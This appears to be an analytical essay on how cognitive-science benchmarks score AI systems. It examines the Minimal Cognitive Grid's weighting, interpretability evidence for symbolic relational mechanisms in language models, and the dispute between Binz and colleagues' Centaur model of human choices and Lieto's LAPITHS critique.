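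More recent tests mostly use visual puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to ten new grids. They tested only models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, scoring 83% on puzzles about finding a centre and 33% on counting. Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so even the best often failed to apply a rule consistently.

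*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses 200 puzzles to test analogies between more distant things. In one puzzle, coloured cells stand for ice that melts on contact with hot water, and the solver has to get the volume of water right. Undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably, and language models did clearly worse. Some of the puzzles are far-fetched. The designers admit this about one based on Kepler's second law, which one participant in six solved.

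Stronger models also have trouble, at least with pictures. In *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 53.1 against a human score of 90.3. This suggests that the grid's full mark for visual processing is too high. The result is weaker evidence about analogy, because a model that misreads a picture will fail however well it reasons about relations.

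### The dispute over weights

Donvito and Lieto also report totals with all three dimensions weighted equally. In their table, METCL still leads language models under equal weights, by 0.415 to 0.396, when the standard generality score is used. Language models lead, by 0.496 to 0.440, only when equal weights are combined with an alternative generality score in which sensory and motor abilities count for a fifth instead of a half. Donvito and Lieto nevertheless write that language models overtake METCL when the dimensions are weighted equally, call this "paradoxical", and conclude that equal weights may be less appropriate.

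Rejecting weights because of the ranking they produce is circular if the grid is supposed to establish the ranking. It looks worse because one of the authors designed METCL, which would drop a place under the rejected weights, although Lieto's weights still rank it behind two programs by other people.

They can also defend the weighting without relying on the result. The grid is meant to measure explanatory power, which for Lieto depends on mechanism, so structure should count for more than breadth or fit. They justify the weight on sensory and motor abilities by citing research that treats perception and action as the basis of higher thought.

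The first part of this defence is sound, given what Lieto wants the grid for, but it is a reason not to add the scores up. Donvito and Lieto hold that breadth and fit should not compensate for missing mechanisms, and in a weighted sum they always can. Language models get 0.27 of their 0.324 from breadth and fit. A minimum structural score, below which the other scores did not count, would express this view better.

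The second part has less effect than it seems to, because all four systems score 0 on sensory and motor abilities. Giving those abilities a weight of one half cuts every generality score by the same proportion, so the system with the broadest abilities loses the most points.

### Mechanisms inside language models

In discussing fluid reasoning, Donvito and Lieto describe language models as "lacking a mechanism to directly encode or reason over relational structures". Researchers who study the models' internal workings have found evidence against this claim.

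Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Psychologists had used such patterns to argue that people process symbols. The model completed 95% of them correctly after two examples. The researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text:

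1. Symbol abstraction heads replace each word with a variable, A or B, according to which other words it matches.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that the variable stands for.

When the researchers copied activity in the first two groups from an ABB problem into an ABA problem, the model's answer shifted as they predicted. When they disabled any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. The variables keep some trace of the particular words, so they are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues point out that human reasoning also depends on content, and suggest that the brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way.

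In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found the same three stages in smaller Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Gemma completed 17% of ABA patterns after one example, but 88% when Wessel copied in the activity of these heads from a run with ten examples. The circuit was therefore present before the model could use it reliably. Its activity on letter-string analogies also grew with more examples, although Wessel leaves open whether this extends to richer reasoning.

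These mechanisms emerge during training without anyone designing them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same patterns and found that variety in the training data mattered more than architecture. Even a plain network without attention developed signs of symbolic processing. The small networks reproduced only the first stage of the circuit found in large models, and they applied the rule to new words in a different way.

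In one experiment, Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word could play either role, and others on data in which each word always played the same role. All the networks scored close to 100% on new problems of the kind they had trained on. But when Li and Webb swapped the internal representation of A for that of B, 98% of answers changed in the first group and almost none in the second. This is a case of underdetermination, and it supports Lieto's claim that equal scores can come from different mechanisms. It also shows that researchers can identify the mechanism, and that it is sometimes the symbolic one.

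Other studies are closer to structure-mapping theory. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two sets of items linked by the same relations. The models learned to arrange the two sets in matching geometric patterns, and then mapped an item to its counterpart by adding a fixed vector. Minegishi and colleagues report similar signs in ordinary pretrained models.

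*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of analogous stories in models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. When a model correctly identified the analogy, more pairs of words across the two stories, such as "water" and "air", were each other's closest match. When it chose wrongly, the match was often stronger with a story that merely shared vocabulary. The models also often failed to apply a relation once they had found it, which people do with little trouble.

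These results are enough to reject the claim that language models have no mechanism for relations, but not enough to give the models a full score. The ABA task contains no competing systems of relations, so it cannot test systematicity. Lee and colleagues counted only mutual best matches, which are one-to-one by definition, so their measure does not show that the model itself enforces one-to-one matching. None of these studies tested for the improvised categories in the metaphor theory. Those categories and property selection together account for 0.4 of the structural weight.

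The evidence is most relevant to one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity. Crediting both would raise the language models' total to 0.423, slightly above METCL's published score but below the 0.462 that METCL would have with its missing point. If researchers also established systematicity, the total would be about 0.57 and language models would move from last place to first. To establish it, researchers would have to show that a model's internal matching favours connected systems of relations over isolated ones, and that disrupting this matching removes the preference from the model's answers.

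## Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices

Unlike most language models, Centaur was designed to model people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on human choices and, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Lieto and four co-authors replied with LAPITHS, a framework named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth. It combines the Minimal Cognitive Grid with two experiments meant to show that other systems can match human data as closely as Centaur does. The journal *Minds and Machines* has accepted their paper.

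### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

Binz and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as a text containing the instructions, the events of each trial and the choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training took about five days on one processor.

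The main measure of Centaur's predictions is negative log-likelihood. For each choice, this is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, with the sign reversed. The score is the average over all choices, and lower is better. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, while one that guessed evenly between two options would score about 0.693.

On participants left out of the training, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, where lower is better. Models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on kinds of experiment that were missing from the training data, including one on logical reasoning, where Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. When Centaur played a gambling task by itself, with its own choices as the history, it earned an average of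 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78.

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a "foundation model of human cognition" and treat such a model as a first step towards a unified theory. According to Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the first draft, from 2024, called Centaur the first true unified model of cognition, and the published article toned this down. Da Pelo and colleagues still criticise Centaur as a proposed "Unified Model of Cognition", a description that fits the draft better than the article. But Binz and colleagues still claim in the article's title that the model captures "human cognition", although most of the evidence concerns behaviour.

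### The two-step task

LAPITHS focuses on one experiment, the two-step task, because Binz and colleagues used it both to test Centaur on a version with a new story and to compare Centaur with brain activity. In the usual version, the participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The participant then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who gives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the experiment.

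The task distinguishes two ways of learning. Suppose a rocket makes one of its rare flights to the red planet, and the participant finds treasure there. A model-free learner just repeats whatever choice led to treasure, so they will take the same rocket again. A model-based learner uses knowledge of the routes, so they will switch to the other rocket, which usually goes to the red planet. People range from one extreme to the other, and so did simulated runs of Centaur.

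Centaur's training data included the task with rockets but not a version with magic carpets. On the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and a specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. The specialised model was at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues had set its parameters using a rocket experiment. Da Pelo and colleagues report a score of 0.58 for a simplified model of this type, with parameters fitted to other participants in the study that introduced the carpet story. Centaur still leads, but by 0.07 rather than 0.10.

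### Centaur's score on the grid

Da Pelo and colleagues derive four structural constraints from research on how people do the task.

| Constraint | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward gradually changes the estimated value of the options | 1/3 | 0 |
| Planning combines the likely destinations with their values | 1/3 | 0 |
| Memory keeps the first choice available until the reward arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
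| Memory holds only about three or four items | 1/6 | 0 |

This gives a structural index of 0.17. Centaur's generality is 0.37, because it handles numbers, reasoning and language but has no vision, other senses or movement. Its performance match is 0.96 and its total is 0.42. When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30%, the total ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

Tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues independently support the zero for limited memory. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*, that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in these tests, whereas people commonly manage about seven.

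The two zeros with the largest weights are less secure. The first constraint concerns estimates of value, and Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur a zero because its parameters do not change during the task. But a network with fixed parameters could still keep a running estimate in its internal activity as it reads the record of earlier trials. They give it a zero for planning because it has no explicit representation of the routes, and they count any behaviour that looks like planning as merely functional. Both judgements are about what happens inside Centaur, which researchers cannot determine from its architecture or behaviour alone. They would have to look for value estimates and representations of the routes in the network's activity, as others have done for symbolic reasoning in Llama. Binz and colleagues propose work of this kind. If researchers found both mechanisms, Centaur's total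 would rise to about 0.75, well above the range that Da Pelo and colleagues found by varying the weights.

The performance match has a different fault, which is that it relies on a human accuracy score that doesn't exist. Accuracy here measures how well a model predicts humans, so Da Pelo and colleagues use the specialised model's 0.58 as a stand-in. Centaur loses marks for differing from that figure, even though it predicts people better than the specialised model does. Its accuracy score is 0.93, while the same formula would give the untrained Llama 0.95, a coin toss 0.90 and a model that predicted every human choice perfectly only 0.63. Correcting this would change the 0.42 very little, because accuracy is just an eighth of the total, but the 0.96 doesn't show how closely Centaur matches people.

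Da Pelo and colleagues have a stronger argument for refusing to give Centaur credit for response times. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain, and that this uncertainty helped to explain 87% of the variation in response times. However, they calculated the uncertainty from Centaur's choice probabilities, so the result shows that those probabilities are good, but not how long Centaur itself takes over a hard choice.

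### Can untrained models do as well?

In the behavioural experiment, Da Pelo and colleagues gave the task to five general-purpose language models that had no special training on human choices. A retrieval system looked up information about each trial and added it to the prompt. The researchers compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions, two for each of 150 trials.

| System | Negative log-likelihood | Source of the probabilities |
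|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | Read from the model |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | Repeated answers |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.55 | Repeated answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 | Repeated answers |
| DeepSeek R1 with retrieval | 0.58 | Repeated answers |
| Specialised model | 0.61 | Read from the model |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | Read from the model |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed | 0.669 | Repeated answers |
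| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed | 0.688 | Repeated answers |
| Guessing | 0.693 | Calculated |

Four of the models were significantly worse than Centaur. The difference between Centaur and the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), and Da Pelo and colleagues describe it as negligible. But a non-significant difference does not establish that two systems are equal, especially with only 300 decisions, compared with the 9,702 that Binz and colleagues had for the carpet task. LAPITHS also does not test whether the difference falls within a set margin, as Binz and colleagues did with a three-point margin to show that Centaur earned about as much as people in the gambling task.

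The retrieved information is a much bigger problem because it gave the general-purpose models the outcomes in advance. For each trial, it listed which planet each rocket would reach and whether each alien would give treasure, and the models were instructed to base their choices on this list. Human participants learned these things only after choosing, and Centaur likewise has to predict a choice before it sees the reward.

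Da Pelo and colleagues added a control experiment without the current trial's rewards, in which Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688. A score of 0.688 means that the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 50.3% on average (a geometric mean), barely better than a coin toss. Both scores are also worse than Llama 3.1's 0.63. It is not obvious why the rewards helped so much, because knowing which alien will give a reward helps to predict a person's choice only if the person tends to pick that alien.

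The scores also measure slightly different things. Da Pelo and colleagues could not consistently obtain probabilities from the commercial services, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the human one. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. A model that assigns one rocket a probability of 60% may then choose it in almost all 150 answers, so the count is a poor estimate of the probability. For this reason, they warn that the comparison with Centaur needs caution.

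The evidence still supports Lieto's argument from underdetermination, that a good fit does not identify the mechanism. Systems that could look up the rewards in advance fitted human choices better than a standard psychological model did, even though they were plainly not learning the task as people do.

In his newsletter post *Minimal Cognitive Grid*, Lieto makes the stronger claim that untrained models equal Centaur. He writes of "equivalent behavioral and neural prediction performances" by systems that had received only the task's reward scheme. The control experiment in the latest version of the paper is evidence against this claim.

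*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides better evidence on the value of training. It compares models with and without training on the same human data, using one measure for all. Training improved the score by 0.138 to 0.295, whereas increasing the size of a trained Qwen model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved it by only 0.019. Larger models predicted people better before this training, so they gained less from it, but the gain was still large at every size.

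### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity. They fitted it on two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. They concluded that training on choices had brought the model's internal representations closer to human brain activity.

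Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write down a predicted activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every decision. They compared the 14 numbers with the human measurements for that decision. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

These figures look far better than Centaur's but measure something else. Binz and colleagues tested whether predictions for a given region rose and fell with its activity during the task. Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which regions are generally more active than others. A model could do well on their test by repeating one list of numbers throughout, since the visual areas are consistently more active in this task than the deeper regions. The same list would be useless on Centaur's test, because its prediction for each region never changes.

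The prompt even supplied such a list. It contained example activity levels for both steps of the first trial, and the two examples correlate at 0.89. A model that copied the first example as its answer for the second step would score within the reported range. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that copying may explain part of the result, and they do not present the two sets of correlations as comparable. They nevertheless conclude that the experiment weakens the evidence for Centaur's likeness to the brain, when it shows only that their own kind of correlation is easy to obtain.

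Their argument against Binz and colleagues' interpretation does not depend on the experiment. A network's activity can help predict brain activity because both carry information about the same choices and rewards, even if the network and the brain process it differently. In a second study by Binz and colleagues, in which people read sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama averaged only 0.007 across layers and was not significant in any single layer.

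### Other tests of Centaur

Independent researchers have produced stronger evidence for Lieto's point by testing Centaur itself. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of the trials. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
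- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur mostly ignored the order and again beat the specialised models on all four.
- They removed everything except the sequence of the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. The first two results are weak evidence of this. In one of the tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in a garden, and the record shows how many points each decision earned, so a reader could work out the task without instructions. The order to choose J is a strange test for a system that predicts people, because if the record shows a participant choosing other letters, the best prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring the order.

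The result with choices alone is more informative because, without any description of the task, Centaur could use only patterns such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. These patterns are real, but they reveal little about how people solve a particular problem. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage came from the history of choices, and that it underperformed on some tasks without this history. But Centaur does not rely on choice history alone, since it predicted people better in Liu and Ding's tests when it had the full text.

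Bowers and his colleagues raise a broader objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They praise the collection of experiments but argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests of the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also think that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, its successful predictions would not explain anything. Orr and colleagues similarly see Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

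Binz has defended Centaur by citing a study in which people watched others play simple games and predicted their moves. The observers predicted human players' moves well but did badly when an equation generated the moves. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting human players with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up on something important to human cognition. The result shows that Centaur learned patterns particular to people and not just a general method for predicting games. But a system trained on millions of human choices could learn such patterns without processing them as people do.

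### From prediction to explanation

Binz and colleagues have a better answer to the charge that prediction explains nothing, because they used Centaur to improve a model that people can understand. They chose an experiment in which participants saw two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked the language model DeepSeek R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

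Binz and colleagues turned this suggestion into a formal model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The new model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted well. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and psychologists can interpret it as an account of how people choose.

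Lieto can accept this result because the explanation comes from the weighted rule that the researchers wrote into their model. Centaur only showed them where their first rule failed. Centaur still contributed to psychology, despite its low structural score. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so without Centaur the researchers would have needed a large new dataset to find the failures.

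The method's value depends on why Centaur predicts well. If a correct prediction relies on the participant's tendency to alternate, the researchers will learn about a habit and not about how people weigh expert advice. Binz and colleagues adopted the weighted rule because it fit the choices, but other rules could fit them equally well. They would need further evidence, such as response times or new cases where rival rules predict different choices, to show that people actually combine the ratings this way.
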